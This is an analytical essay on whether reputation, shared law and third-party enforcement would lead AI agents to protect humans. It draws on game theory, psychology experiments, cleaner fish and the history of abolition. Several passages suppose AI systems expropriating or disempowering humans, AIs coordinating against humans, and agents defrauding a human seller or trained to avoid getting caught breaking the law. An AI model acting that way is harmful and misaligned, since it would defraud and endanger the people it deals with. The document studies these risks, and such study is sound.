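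Legal changes might make human leverage last longer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that, under current law, humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's dominant strategy is to disempower or destroy the other. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, as corporations can. Both sides could then make many small deals over time, and each would have something to lose from a conflict. Assadi, who makes a similar proposal, points out that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. If AIs don't, the trade that was supposed to protect humans would stop.

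### Laws that agents and humans share

A third reason for observers to care, if it is sound, would remain even after humans lost their bargaining power. In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues that humans should worry less about the values of future robots than about whether robots and humans live under the same law. He compares the situation to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals, but she needs them to respect her property, not to share her values. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their savings in a world they no longer run if robots keep the peace with them by the same law they use among themselves.

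Hanson's follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why the robots would not rob the retirees. A majority today could seize the wealth of everyone over 100 years old, but it would first have to coordinate, which is difficult. Success would make the next seizure easier to organise, so each member of the majority would have more reason to fear being next. Groups that are well integrated into society are even harder to attack, because they hear of the plan early, can retaliate and have partners who would suffer with them. Assadi applies the argument to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He believes they refrain mainly because taking it would destroy trust in property everywhere.

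The more humans own, the more AI systems would have to fear future losses for that fear to protect humans. Suppose that AI systems seize all human wealth and divide it in proportion to their own, and that the precedent raises each system's chance of later losing everything. If humans own 5% of all wealth, each system gains about 5.3%, so it loses on average if the added risk is more than 5%. If humans own 90%, each system becomes ten times richer, and the added risk would have to exceed 90%. These figures ignore losses from fighting and assume that the systems are risk-neutral. Part of the disagreement between Hanson and his critics comes from different assumptions about how much humans own. Hanson is thinking of retirees with a modest share of a vast economy, while the If Anyone Builds It essay describes AIs that are asked to pretend that humans control almost everything on Earth.

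The critics also object that the precedent might not frighten AIs, because a rule that protects only AIs' property would let them rob humans without putting one another at risk. The essay notes that human law protects animals only to the extent that humans choose, and that people began respecting the property of other cultures only recently. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to an AIs-only rule, if a single AI comes to dominate, or if some AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rights. He thinks the AIs-only rule is less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations of humans and AIs, because the obvious coalitions would then include humans.

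In Assadi's historical cases, mistreating outsiders sometimes harmed the group that did it and sometimes benefited it. Andrew Jackson's administration expelled the Cherokee despite treaties with them, and Assadi argues that this harmed Americans because other tribes became less willing to trust their offers. Here mistreating one group of outsiders did damage a reputation, although among other outsiders. The colonisation of Tasmania seems to him the clearest case in which total expropriation benefited those who carried it out. The colonists were far more powerful than the Tasmanians, there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with and the two societies had met suddenly.

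In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace worries that a clear line between humans and AIs could let AIs act together against humans without conspiring, because each may expect the others to take its side. An attack on humans would also frighten other groups less, because the victims would look like a special case. She therefore warns against separate laws or systems for humans and AIs. A registry that records only what agents do to one another would be a small step toward such separation.

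Even if the argument from shared law succeeds, it protects humans better from mass expropriation than from petty fraud. Legal systems survive a great deal of shoplifting, and the theft of one $300 lens is unlikely to shake a freight company's property rights, so the freight agent has no reason to see the theft as a threat to itself. A court could still help the photographer by ordering the shop to pay her back, which would make the fraud unprofitable whatever other agents thought of it. The judgment would also be a public record that every agent could read, so they would not have to choose between her word and the shop's. But $300 may be too little for her to sue over.

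### Agents that care, and penalties for those that overlook harm

The freight agent might care about human welfare because its developer trained it to. That would make w positive without any threat from humans, but caring a little may not be enough. Say the freight agent counts a dollar lost by a human as ten cents lost by itself. Refusing the shop costs it $17 and doesn't return the lens, so the refusal is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 0.57 future frauds of $300 each. That is unlikely if the shop can go to another carrier the same afternoon. If all carriers refused together, they could easily prevent that many, but each would prefer to leave the refusing to the others.

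Competition makes this worse. Hendrycks expects some companies to replace an instruction such as "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and expects their agents to outperform more scrupulous ones because they have more options. Good values are also hard for others to check. Grace observes in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* that people can tell whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but can hardly tell whether its decisions about breaks were the best ones by some agreed set of values. She concludes that rules will matter more than values unless one AI quickly becomes so powerful that only its programmer has a say. So the freight agent's company could more easily show that it follows a rule against serving known fraudsters than that its agent cares about photographers.

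Second-order enforcement, penalising those who go on dealing with a known wrongdoer, could solve the problem of agents leaving it to others to refuse. The condition for restraint applies here too, but the temptation is smaller: it is one customer's business, which is rarely worth the risk of losing all the others. If the shop's business is worth 0.05 a round to the freight agent, and its standing with all other agents is worth 1, a chance of about 0.6% of being penalised is enough to make refusal the better choice at δ = 0.9.

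But some agent has to impose the penalty, and it loses a partner by doing so. Grace's account of law describes how a large group might sustain such penalties. Everyone commits to siding with whoever is being dominated, and anyone who breaks the commitment can expect punishment from the rest. Anyone who hears of a plot and doesn't report it also risks punishment, so plotters find it hard to recruit a majority without being exposed. She sees nothing specifically human in this mechanism. But compassion and conformity may also help keep human law stable, and AIs might have less of both.

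Stern judging already includes this kind of enforcement, because any agent that helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation. If agents count the fraud against the shop, a freight agent that extends it credit gets a bad reputation. If they do not, the shop is still in good standing, and a freight agent that refuses it credit for the photographer's sake gets the bad reputation instead. Simple standing also penalizes that refusal, but it never penalizes a freight agent for serving a bad shop. So the two rules that sustain cooperation best would both punish the first agents to stand up for humans. Once the others had joined them, only stern judging would give observers a reputational reason to refuse a bad shop.

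### Whether pressure to cooperate would favour humans

Hendrycks and Vallstrom both expect evolution to shape advanced AI, but they seem to reach opposite conclusions. Evolution here includes cultural and commercial selection, such as companies copying the best-performing AI systems.

Hendrycks argues that most of the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature, including reciprocity, would leave humans out. Selection for helping relatives would favour AIs helping one another, since humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Selection between groups makes members kinder to one another and more hostile to rivals, and groups made up only of AIs would probably outcompete mixed ones. He does not think that more intelligent AIs would keep humans safe by reasoning better about morality. That would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans and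 that AIs choose to act on them.

Vallstrom starts from the view that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation. A hunter who shares a large catch loses little, because extra meat soon stops being useful to her. A partner who remembers the gift may keep her alive after a bad hunt. He argues that returns to wealth diminish in the same way, so cooperation should increase as societies grow richer, and that advanced AIs would face similar pressure. He cites falling prejudice and violence over the last few centuries as evidence. His experimental evidence is mixed. When the stakes in bargaining games rise, people reject unfair offers less often but also tend to offer a smaller share.

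His mechanism does not obviously help the photographer. In his simulations, players make generous offers partly because generosity gets them better partners, and someone with nothing to contribute gives them no such reason to be generous. Diminishing returns also leave the purchasing agent's decision unchanged if they apply equally to both sides. If wealth halves the value to the agent of both the lens and other agents' cooperation, then g and v both halve and the condition for restraint stays the same. Greater wealth would help mainly because agents that already care somewhat about humans would sacrifice less by being kind.

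Vallstrom himself does not expect advanced AIs to look after everyone. He applies the theory to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations, and suggests that old civilisations and their AIs have little to gain from contacting us. He thinks such an AI would probably help if helping required little of it and another advanced AI or society asked it to, and that we would hardly blame it for not having saved the Neanderthals. He also infers how aliens behave from the fact that we see none, an inference that fails if none exist. Vallstrom and Hendrycks both allow for AIs that cooperate with one another, but neither gives those AIs much reason to punish one of their own for neglecting a human.

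### How a few committed agents might change the rest

If agents in a market have settled into ignoring harm to humans, no single observer gains by starting to count it. A group of agents with a fixed policy might still shift the market. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, modeled a related problem in which an artificial agent with a fixed strategy joins a population of 100 players, who stand in for humans and copy whichever strategies do well. Each player keeps private opinions of the others, and disagreements between these opinions undermine cooperation.

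Without an artificial agent, the population cooperates very little under any rule except image scoring, and only moderately under that one. The researchers then added an agent that helps players it considers good and refuses the rest. Under image scoring and simple standing, cooperation rises even if only a small share of each player's encounters are with this agent. Stern judging requires more frequent encounters, after which cooperation jumps almost to its maximum. The agent deals directly with many players and can tell defectors from cooperators more easily than they can, so it mostly refuses defectors. Under most rules, the players' own opinions of cooperators and defectors also diverge.

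An artificial agent that always refuses to help reduces cooperation in most cases, but so does one that always helps if reputations follow the image scoring or simple standing norm. Agents that trade politely with everyone, including known fraudsters, could therefore make a market worse for humans.

Pires and Santos did not model harm to outsiders, so their result shows only that a fixed minority can change how a population judges its own members. The earlier example suggests roughly how large a minority humans would need. Suppose some agents always refuse to deal with known exploiters of humans, while the rest deal with them as usual. An exploiter then loses only the committed agents' share of v. With g = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, those agents would have to supply about 42% of the cooperation that a patient agent receives to deter exploitation if one fraud in ten became known, or 24% if half did.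 A single small firm could not reach either figure, but the developer of a widely used model or the operator of a large marketplace might.

Once patient agents had stopped exploiting humans, most of the agents that still did so would be ones that also cheat other agents. Carriers outside such a group would then start refusing agents that exploit humans, to avoid unpaid bills, without the group having to persuade them.

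## Experiments on whether people and animals judge the treatment of outsiders

The weight on harm to humans, w, has so far been an invented number. Experiments with people and fish cannot establish its value for AI agents, but they help explain when observers care how someone treats outsiders. Some experiments measure how participants themselves treat outsiders, which corresponds to the purchasing agent's decision to cheat the photographer. Others measure how participants judge someone else's treatment of outsiders, which corresponds to the freight agent's decision about credit, and only these bear directly on w.

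### Favouritism and the expected audience

Psychologists can produce ingroup favouritism within minutes by sorting strangers according to something trivial, such as which of two painters they prefer. *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) contrasts two explanations. According to the social identity approach, favouritism is a preference, because people who identify with a group value its members' welfare more. According to Yamagishi's theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, it comes from beliefs about reputation. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, by the same researchers, divides this theory into three parts: people expect fellow members to cooperate, want a good reputation among them, and expect help in return from members other than the ones they helped.

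Yamagishi and Mifune (2008) tested the theory with a dictator game, in which one player receives all the money and decides alone how much to give the other. The recipient makes no decision, so cannot retaliate. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* reports that dictators favoured their own group when both players knew each other's group, but not when the dictator knew the recipient's group and the recipient did not know the dictator's. If dictators simply preferred their own group, they should have favoured fellow members in both cases. The result fits a concern for reputation, because a recipient who did not know the dictator's group could not think badly of the dictator as a disloyal member.

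This experiment measures how people treat outsiders. It suggests that they favour insiders partly because they expect insiders, rather than outsiders, to hold a stingy gift against them.

Romano, Balliet and Wu (2017), in *Unbounded indirect reciprocity*, questioned this interpretation. The earlier experiments often involved a single encounter with no later dealings, and they did not test whether concern for reputation caused the favouritism. Telling both players which group the other belonged to might also have made them identify more strongly with their own. Romano and colleagues ran five online experiments with 2,814 participants, each of whom could give away or contribute up to 100 lottery tickets. In the first two, the researchers either revealed each participant's choice to people the participant would deal with later or kept it anonymous. In the other three, the participant's partner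 either could or could not send a message to a later partner. The first four experiments grouped people by their supposed results on a task of estimating numbers of dots. The fifth used Republicans and Democrats, on the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017.

| Task | Participants | Tickets given when reputation was at stake | Tickets given when it was not | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
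| Dictator game | 619 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 0.30 |
| Contributing to a common pool | 607 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 0.20 |
| Dictator game, then a trust game | 613 | 38.5 | 31.7 | 0.28 |
| Two prisoner's dilemmas | 360 | 43.6 | 32.1 | 0.38 |
| Two prisoner's dilemmas between party supporters | 615 | 45.4 | 40.7 | 0.16 |

The pooled effect of reputation was small (d = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.35), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The effect was about as large for outsiders as for insiders. Depending on the experiment, the data were roughly 7 to 50 times as likely if group membership made no difference to the effect of reputation as if it did. Participants still favoured their own group in some of the experiments. Party supporters, for instance, gave 45.8 tickets to their own side and 40.1 to the other. But this favouritism was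 no stronger when their reputation was at stake.

Both lines of research find that people are more generous when others may judge them, but they conflict over whether favouritism depends on reputation. Favouritism disappeared when Yamagishi and Mifune removed the reputational risk, while Romano and colleagues found about as much of it in anonymous choices as in public ones.

The two findings may be compatible if people use group membership to guess who will hear about their conduct, unless they are told. Yamagishi and Mifune left their participants to guess, whereas Romano and colleagues told theirs who would find out and that they would deal with those people later. In models such as that of Nakamura and Masuda, favouritism also depends on who shares information with whom. Another possible explanation is that Yamagishi and Mifune hid the giver's group from the recipient, while Romano and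 colleagues hid the giver's choice from later partners. Givers whose choices were hidden in this way might still have cared what the recipient thought of a fellow member. Both explanations are uncertain. A later experiment by Imada, Mifune and Zibell found that people expect outsiders as well as insiders to gossip about how they treat insiders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people assume gossip stays inside the group.

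If the first explanation is right, the purchasing agent might treat the photographer better once it knew that its future carriers would read her complaint. But none of the three gossip experiments let an outsider complain to the participant's own group, as the photographer would have to do. In one, the first partner was always an insider, who could send a message to an insider or an outsider. In the other two, the first and later partners always came from the same group.

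### How observers judge a refusal

Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, measured judgement directly. They sorted 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 donors on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The donors differed in their own group, the recipient's group, whether they had donated, and whether the recipient had donated or kept everything in the previous five rounds.

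For pairs from the same group, participants rated a donor about 16 points lower for refusing a generous recipient than for refusing a stingy one, but only about 4 points higher for helping a generous recipient than for helping a stingy one. They rated refusals of stingy recipients as roughly neutral, so their rule fell between image scoring, under which every refusal is bad, and simple standing, under which refusing a bad recipient is excused.

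Tateishi and Imada expected people to pay more attention to the recipient's reputation when the donor and recipient were both insiders. When the donor helped, the recipient's reputation did matter about 6 points more for two insiders than for two outsiders. When the donor refused, there was no clear difference, so participants judged a refusal among outsiders by much the same standard as one among insiders. This is mildly encouraging for the photographer, since it suggests that people still judge behavior outside their own group. But the study compared pairs of insiders with pairs of outsiders, whereas the freight agent has to judge an insider who wronged an outsider.

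The experiment also gives a reason not to treat a bad rating as a penalty. When Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would donate to each donor, participants said they were more willing to donate to someone who had refused a generous recipient than to someone who had refused a stingy one. This contradicts their ratings, and the researchers have no clear explanation. The question was hypothetical, so people might behave differently with money at stake.

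In third-party punishment experiments, observers must pay to punish someone. *Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) describes one with members of two small indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One player, the dictator, divided money between himself and a recipient. A third person, who had no stake in the division, could then pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. The researchers varied which of the three belonged to the same group.

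Punishers protected victims from their own group much more than victims from the other group, whichever group the dictator belonged to. Dictators expected lighter punishment from a member of their own group, and violated the sharing norm more often when such a person was the judge. By this pattern, the photographer in the lens case is in the worst position a victim can be in, because she is human and both the judge and the offender, the purchasing agent, are agents.

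These results are less favourable to outsiders than the ratings in Japan, and several differences could explain that. The groups in Papua New Guinea were real communities, while the Japanese participants had just learned that they preferred Klee. Punishment also cost money, unlike the ratings, so an observer might think that an outsider was wronged and still be unwilling to pay to punish the offender. The freight agent would likewise have to give up a customer.

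### Cruelty to animals and a person's character

People also judge how others treat animals, which cannot complain to anyone. In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (2011), Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier asked people about two men who learned that their girlfriends had been unfaithful. One beat up his girlfriend, and the other beat up his girlfriend's cat. People considered the attack on the woman the worse act but the man who attacked the cat the worse person. Observers can therefore give a victim less moral weight and still judge whoever harmed it more harshly.

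The freight agent could likewise take the fraud as a warning without caring much about the photographer's loss. But the study measured opinions of the men's character, not whether anyone would refuse to do business with them.

Customary harms seem to have a much weaker effect. Ruby and Heine (2011), in *Meat, morals, and masculinity*, asked meat eaters and vegetarians to rate people who followed either diet, and both groups rated the vegetarians as more virtuous. Yet most people eat meat, and they lend money to and trade with one another without asking about it. One reason may be that conduct nearly everyone shares cannot distinguish cheats from honest partners, as the earlier calculation of the freight agent's risk suggests.

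Beating a cat also breaks a rule that most people accept, while eating chicken does not. An observer can therefore take the beating as a sign that the man will break other rules.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The clearest case of reputation working across species is the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. The wrasse prefers to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin. When it does, it cheats the client, which came to be cleaned and leaves slightly injured. Other clients often wait nearby and can see what happens.

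Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested in aquariums how client fish respond to a cleaner's treatment of other clients, and how cleaners behave when that response has consequences. In the first experiment, client fish could watch one cleaner cooperating with another client and a second cleaner whose conduct they could not assess. They spent more time near the cleaner they had seen cooperate. In the second experiment, cleaners fed from plates that stood in for clients. They learned to eat more of the food they liked less when eating their favourite could also lose them access to a second plate.

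This works even if the clients don't care about one another. A client that sees a cleaner bite another fish learns that it might be bitten too, and it can avoid the risk by swimming away. The cleaner then loses a meal. The client therefore has a selfish reason to watch, and it loses little by leaving. It also doesn't matter that the cleaner is another species, because the clients are judging a service they are about to use.

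Other human sellers are in the photographer's position here, and they could read about the false refund and refuse to deal with the shop. Bshary and Grutter's experiments had no equivalent of the freight agent, which would be like a second cleaner fish that sees the bite. A cleaner fish has no need to worry that its neighbour will eat its mucus.

Cleaner fish sometimes punish one another for biting clients. They often work in pairs, and a client that one of them has bitten may leave both. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2010), in *Punishers benefit from third-party punishment in fish*, found that male cleaners chase females that bite clients, and that the females then feed more cooperatively. The male gets more to eat as a result, so he is protecting his own meal even though he appears to be protecting the client.

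This is close to what the photographer needs from the freight agent. The male cleaner punishes because the client can leave, and its departure hurts him even though he did not bite. If clients could not leave, or if each cleaner lost only its own clients, the male would have no reason to punish. Likewise, the freight agent would have a reason to act if people who heard about the lens stopped using every business that dealt with the shop.

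### When the outsiders are bots

In the reverse of this report's case, the community is human and the outsiders are machines. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, ran two such experiments with people in the United States. Players could keep tokens worth money or give them away, which doubled the tokens' value. Players never received help back directly from the person they had helped.

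The first experiment, with 2,192 participants, placed two people and two bots in each ring of four players. Each player gave between 0 and 10 tokens to the next player, after seeing how many that player had just given to someone else. The bots matched the amount their recipient had just given. In half of the conditions, participants knew which players were bots, and in the other half, the researchers told them that all four players were human. The bots followed the same rule in both cases, so any difference had to come from knowing about them.

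Participants who knew about the bots gave 0.54 fewer tokens on average. People whose recipient was a known bot gave about 0.7 fewer, which accounted for the whole decline. Whether a person's own reward would come from a bot or a human made no detectable difference, and people said they cared about their reputation equally in both conditions. They thought a bot deserved help less, and this largely accounted for the smaller gifts. The losses spread around the ring because a player who gave one token less received about 0.4 fewer in return.

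The second experiment involved no deception and separated treatment from judgement. Each of 1,985 participants decided 16 times whether to give away a token. Some decisions were private. In others, an observer would learn of the choice and could then reward it. In the rest, the participant was the observer and decided whether to give a token to someone who had or had not helped a third party.

The results for treatment resemble those of Romano and colleagues. The odds of giving to a bot were about a sixth of the odds of giving to a human. An audience raised the odds of giving about threefold for humans and about fivefold for bots. Reputation therefore improved the treatment of the outsiders, but participants were still much less likely to give to them than to humans.

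As observers, participants gave tokens at these rates:

| Whom the observer could reward | Had helped a human | Had not helped a human | Had helped a bot | Had not helped a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 68% | 16% | 63% | 22% |
| A bot | 43% | 12% | 43% | 11% |

A human who helped another human was 52 percentage points more likely to receive a token than one who did not. When the potential recipient of help was a bot, the difference was 41 points, so observers counted the treatment of bots about four fifths as much as the treatment of humans. This is the closest these experiments come to estimating how much observers discount harm to an outsider, and the discount is fairly small. People gave much less to bots than to humans, but they were still less likely to reward someone who had given a bot nothing.

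Even a small discount can determine whether helping covers its cost, depending on the number of observers. Helping costs one token, and a reward is worth two because tokens double when someone gives them away. With one observer, helping a human raises the expected reward by 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 tokens, which just covers the cost. Helping a bot raises it by 0.41 × 2 = 0.82 tokens, which does not. With two observers who responded in the same way, helping either one would cover the cost.

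In the bottom row of the table, observers rewarded generous bots much more than selfish ones, but it made no difference to them whether the bot had helped a human or another bot. People held the treatment of bots to a lower standard only when the actor was human. They may expect humans to show some loyalty to one another but not expect this of bots.

Harrell and Traeger review other studies with similar findings. In an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, people were less willing to punish someone for refusing to share with a bot than for refusing to share with a person. In another study, observers found aggressive driving more acceptable towards an autonomous vehicle than towards a human driver. Makovi and colleagues traced their result to uncertainty about how others think bots should be treated. Telling participants how widely people agreed on the norm could reduce the gap in trust between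 groups with and without bots.

These comparisons may exaggerate how much people discount outsiders in general. The participants did not learn what would happen to a bot's tokens, and many may have assumed that a program has no use for money, whereas the photographer can clearly use $300. That assumption cannot explain everything, because Harrell and Traeger note that people are also less generous to bots when a human receives the bots' earnings. The only harm in the experiments was also a missed gift, and an agent that refuses to give a human something for nothing does much less harm than one that takes her lens.

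*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two further experiments, with 4,171 participants, in which people's dealings with bots also affected how they treated other people. If habits spread this way, someone's conduct towards machines could help other people predict how that person will behave.

### AI agents as observers

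The findings about how outsiders are treated probably carry over to AI agents more easily than the findings about how observers judge that treatment. Cleaner fish learned to feed against their preference because they lost food when they cheated, and Chiva Gil's learning agents learned to cooperate selectively without human feelings about reputation. A purchasing agent whose developer trains it on long-term profit could similarly learn to be honest with humans if their complaints reached its future partners. It would not need to regard humans as members of its group.

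An observer's judgment is harder to predict. People who see a man beat a cat infer that he lacks empathy because they know roughly what leads a person to do such a thing. A purchasing agent might cheat the photographer because its owner told it to recover as much money as possible from every seller, or because of a quirk in its training that affects only refund forms. The owner's instruction would give the freight agent good reason to distrust the shop, whatever software the shop used, while the quirk would be little evidence of whether the shop pays its carriers. An agent with access to the purchasing agent's instructions might distinguish these cases better than a human could, and might then excuse frauds that a human observer would count as evidence of bad character.

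Agents might also draw the boundary of their group somewhere else. The participants in these experiments belonged to an obvious group or had just been assigned to one, but an agent could see its group as the agents from its own developer, the agents on its platform, or everyone with an account there, including the photographer. The experiments with dots and paintings suggest that people can adopt a new boundary quickly, but they give no reason to expect agents to adopt any particular one.

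Human reactions could still give agents a common interest in policing fraud. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews evidence that people may see machines as more alike than humans are, and so take one biased machine as a sign that others are biased too. If people generalised about dishonesty in the same way, honest agents would lose sales because of the false refund, which would put them in the position of the male cleaner whose client has just left. That common interest would be weaker if people could easily tell agents apart by their records, as participants in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment did when they rewarded generous bots and passed over selfish ones. Such records would help the photographer avoid the shop, but other agents would then have less to lose from what the shop did to her.

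## How societies have extended and withdrawn moral concern

The experiments lasted minutes and put a few tokens at risk, whereas societies have changed whom they protect over years or decades, with fortunes and lives at stake. Historians know some of these changes well enough to compare them with the lens case. For each change, it matters when mistreating an outsider began or stopped lowering a person's standing among insiders, and who caused this. Private disapproval matters less, because people can disapprove of an act for generations and still lend money to those who commit it.

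### The expanding circle and its critics

The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that benevolence starts with the family and spreads by stages to a class, a nation and all humanity, until it affects how people treat animals. He expected different ages to share this direction but hold different moral standards. The philosopher Peter Singer used the passage as the epigraph to *The expanding circle*, where he argues that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and community members, and that reasoning turned it into an ethic people choose and extend. Someone who has to justify an act needs reasons that others can accept, and outsiders can also give "it would hurt me" as a reason.

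Trade and contact may also extend moral concern. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat strangers fairly. Manoli and Pauketat (2023), in *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, review evidence that contact between groups reduces prejudice and that concern for one kind of being can carry over to another. A political campaign can also influence observers by making them reluctant to be seen with the offender.

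The essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, objects that this history leaves out those who have lost moral concern. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on affairs of state and feared the consequences of neglecting a god's sacrifices. Snakes were sacred in many religions and are now merely animals. The dead once had claims on their descendants, who now forget their great-grandparents' names and sell the family estate for a good price. Prisoners may be worse off too. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and notes that television treats prison rape as comedy. He argues that people call it progress when the circle of moral concern widens, but define whatever it comes to exclude as not worth counting. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, which also warns against judging the trend by today's standards, adds the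 example of children, whose freedom to wander has shrunk as adults put their safety ahead of their happiness.

Some of Gwern's examples are weaker than others. He quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which is a change in factual belief, not a moral advance. The same applies to the gods, who cannot be mistreated if they do not exist. His examples of prisoners and graves are stronger because both exist.

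In classical Athens, a man chosen as archon, one of the chief magistrates, had to answer questions about his fitness for office, including whether he paid his taxes and whether he had family tombs and where they were. His treatment of the dead was part of his record. Candidates for office no longer face that question, although no one campaigned against honoring the dead. A registry of AI agents could lose its field for human complaints in the same way, if its designers found that the field didn't help predict anything their customers wanted to know.

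### Concern that depends on feeling safe

Buchanan and Powell try to explain both the widening and the narrowing of moral concern. They compare exclusive morality to the armour of the water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour uses energy and slows them down. Buchanan and Powell think people likewise become more exclusive when they see signs that outsiders bring violence, disease or competition for scarce resources. But a group that excludes outsiders loses trade, marriages and alliances, so groups that could become less exclusive when those signs were absent would have done better than groups that never could.

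They therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. Safety and prosperity make it possible but do not guarantee it. Believing that outsiders are dangerous has the same effect as real danger, so leaders who profit from hostility can create it by persuading people that outsiders are a threat. Gwern similarly notes that the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and he suspects that this restraint would vanish if the country faced a real threat.

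The theory does not easily explain moralities that protect those who can offer nothing in return, such as animals. Buchanan and Powell attribute these partly to people's ability to examine and change their norms. In a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard agrees that moral judgments have effects of their own but points out that people could also change their norms for the worse. He thinks much of the explanation must lie in the power of the question "How would you feel if it were done to you?" It is uncertain whether that question would influence an AI agent.

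### How the slave trade lost its respectability

In Britain in the 1750s and 1760s, a man could buy and sell Africans and keep his credit, his friends and his seat in Parliament. John Newton, who captained slave ships in the 1750s, recalled in 1764 that people considered it a genteel occupation. William Beckford, who owned plantations in Jamaica, served twice as Lord Mayor of London in the 1760s.

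Burnard's *Slavery and the Enlightenment in Jamaica and the British Empire, 1760–1772* traces the start of a change to the same decade. The brutal repression of Tacky's Rebellion, an uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica in 1760, shocked a growing humanitarian audience in Britain. Some Britons came to see West Indian planters as especially vicious. Burnard's *Powerless masters* argues that as abolitionist attacks increased, planters became relatively powerless to define their own image.

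Formerly enslaved authors supplied much of the testimony. In 1781 the crew of the slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 Africans overboard, and the owners claimed the insurance. The courts treated the killings as a commercial dispute. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, took the news to the campaigner Granville Sharp in 1783. Sharp tried to get the crew prosecuted for murder and failed, but the story spread. Ottobah Cugoano published an attack on slavery in 1787. Equiano published his autobiography in 1789 and promoted it on tours around the country.

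They had allies whom British readers already trusted. Thomas Clarkson travelled more than 35,000 miles to collect evidence and organise support, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. Some witnesses came from inside the business, including James Towne, a slave-ship carpenter who testified to a Commons committee in 1791, according to UK Parliament's *Key dates*. The National Library of Scotland records that Hercules Ross, who owned an estate in Jamaica, also gave evidence and publicly supported ending the trade. In a confession published in 1788, Newton wrote that he now shuddered at what he had done.

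Petitions against the slave trade showed politicians how far opinion had moved. New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007) puts the number in 1788 at 183, though other counts are closer to 100. In 1792 Parliament received 519, including 185 from Scotland, where William Dickson had toured for three months on behalf of the London campaigners. Many people who signed could not vote. The planters and merchants organised petitions too, as UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes.

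The sugar boycott extended the blame for slavery from planters to their customers. After the Commons rejected an abolition bill in 1791 by 163 votes to 88, campaigners urged households to give up slave-grown sugar. William Fox calculated in a pamphlet that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. Campaigners aimed their leaflets mainly at women, who bought most of the household's food. MyLearning describes shops that stocked only "free-labour sugar" from India, and sugar bowls and milk jugs with abolitionist slogans, so guests at tea could see the hostess's position on slavery.

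New Internationalist estimates that 300,000 people gave up sugar and that sales fell by a third. The boycott probably did not cause the whole fall. Great Britain had about ten million people, so abstainers were only 3% of the population, or perhaps 15% if each represented a household of five. The revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had also begun in August 1791 and pushed up the price of sugar across Europe. These figures also don't show whether abstainers thought worse of neighbours who kept buying sugar, which second-order enforcement would require.

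The law changed much more slowly than the planters' reputation. An Act of 1788 limited how many people a slave ship could carry. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, with a fine of £100 for each enslaved person found on board, and in 1811 it made slave trading a felony punishable by up to 14 years' transportation. Slavery itself continued in the colonies until Parliament passed an Act to abolish it in 1833, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the British Slave Trade*. That Act paid the owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

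Historians disagree about how much the loss of reputation mattered. Petley, in *Slaveholders and Revolution*, argues that neither the American war nor the rise of abolitionism determined the planters' fate, and stresses the radicalisation of the French and Haitian revolutions and the long war that followed. The same events only partly fit Buchanan and Powell's theory. Fear of revolution made mass petitioning look subversive and stalled the campaign in the 1790s, as they would predict. But Parliament abolished the slave trade during the war against Napoleon, when Britain was far from safe.

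### Cruelty to animals becomes an offence

In early nineteenth-century England, beating a horse to death was mainly an offence against its owner, and an owner could legally beat his own horse. In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish member of Parliament, persuaded Parliament to pass an Act against the cruel treatment of horses, cattle and sheep. A magistrate could fine an offender between ten shillings and five pounds, or imprison him for up to three months if he did not pay. Another Act in 1835 extended protection to dogs and bulls and banned bear-baiting and cockfighting.

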